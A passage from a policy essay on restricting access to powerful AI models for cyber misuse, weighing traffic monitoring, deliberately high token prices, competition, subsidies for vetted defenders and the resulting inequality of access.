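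Companies have done some of this themselves. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. It has since announced a system that lets business customers keep the data on their own infrastructure, which suggests that monitoring can work without a central store of everyone's conversations. The June order shows how governments could use such systems. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have blocked foreigners and kept serving Americans.

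Ord doubts that governments could control inference through chips, which partly answers Leicht's concern. Ord is probably right about open-weight models, which people can run privately on rented chips. Leicht's concern applies better to closed models, since all their users depend on a handful of developers. A government that wanted to monitor AI use would therefore find it easier to watch law-abiding customers than criminals running open weights.

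### High prices as a deliberate barrier

A developer could also keep a dangerous model expensive on purpose. A high price applies even to people the safeguards miss, and the developer doesn't need to identify them. Pricing would work best against crimes with thin profit margins or thousands of victims.

To stop more capable attackers, the price would have to be extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for a median of $168, and its output tokens cost $40 per million:

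| Aim | Necessary increase | Price of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost to $1,000, the budget of RAND's lone amateur | 6-fold | About $240 |
| Raise it to $10,000, the budget of a professional hacker | 60-fold | About $2,400 |
| Raise it to $1 million, the budget of a major criminal group | 6,000-fold | About $240,000 |

Very few legitimate customers would pay even the second of these prices. At the central rate of decline, a sixfold increase in cost would also disappear in about 13 months.

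Competition could greatly shorten the time that high costs limit access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. To save computing capacity, Anthropic had planned to drop it from subscription plans and charge for each use. But OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* describes as similar in performance at a third of the cost. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that Anthropic could not keep to its plan against this competition. On 20 July, six weeks after launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Competition would put the same pressure on a price meant to deter criminals rather than save computing capacity.

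High prices also burden defenders, who often have to search more than attackers do. In the earlier example of a program with 20 flaws, doubling the price of tokens would cost the attacker another $10,000 and a thorough defender another $90,000.

A developer can subsidise defenders to offset a high price. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens at Mythos Preview's price and would buy 2 trillion at Fable 5's. Credits also reach only the defenders a developer has chosen. Once it has vetted them, it can refuse dangerous requests from everyone else, which makes the high price unnecessary.

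Anthropic now does roughly that. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same standard price, so who can use it without the strictest safeguards depends only on vetting.

Deliberately high prices would hurt poorer users the most, and would burden a student or a small charity much more than a ransomware gang. In his 2025 essay, Leicht observed that the best AI had until recently cost about $20 a month, so a president and an ordinary citizen could use the same model. He expected expensive reasoning models to end that and to make unequal access a political issue. When Anthropic revised its plans in July, subscribers on the cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit for Fable 5 and then had to pay for each use.

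Whole countries could fall behind in the same way. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points out that falling prices make last year's capabilities cheap without making the newest ones affordable, and firms or defenders may need the newest to compete. He expects computing shortages and security rules to limit access even if nobody sets prices to exclude people, and he fears a lasting division between countries with frontier AI and those without it. He would rather reduce the need for restrictions by building more data centres and making societies harder to attack.

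A developer worried about misuse can usually do better by limiting what an unverified account may spend or attempt each month and giving verified defenders free or cheap access. Small users could still afford the model, but someone planning a $10,000 attack would have to spread it over many accounts or several months.
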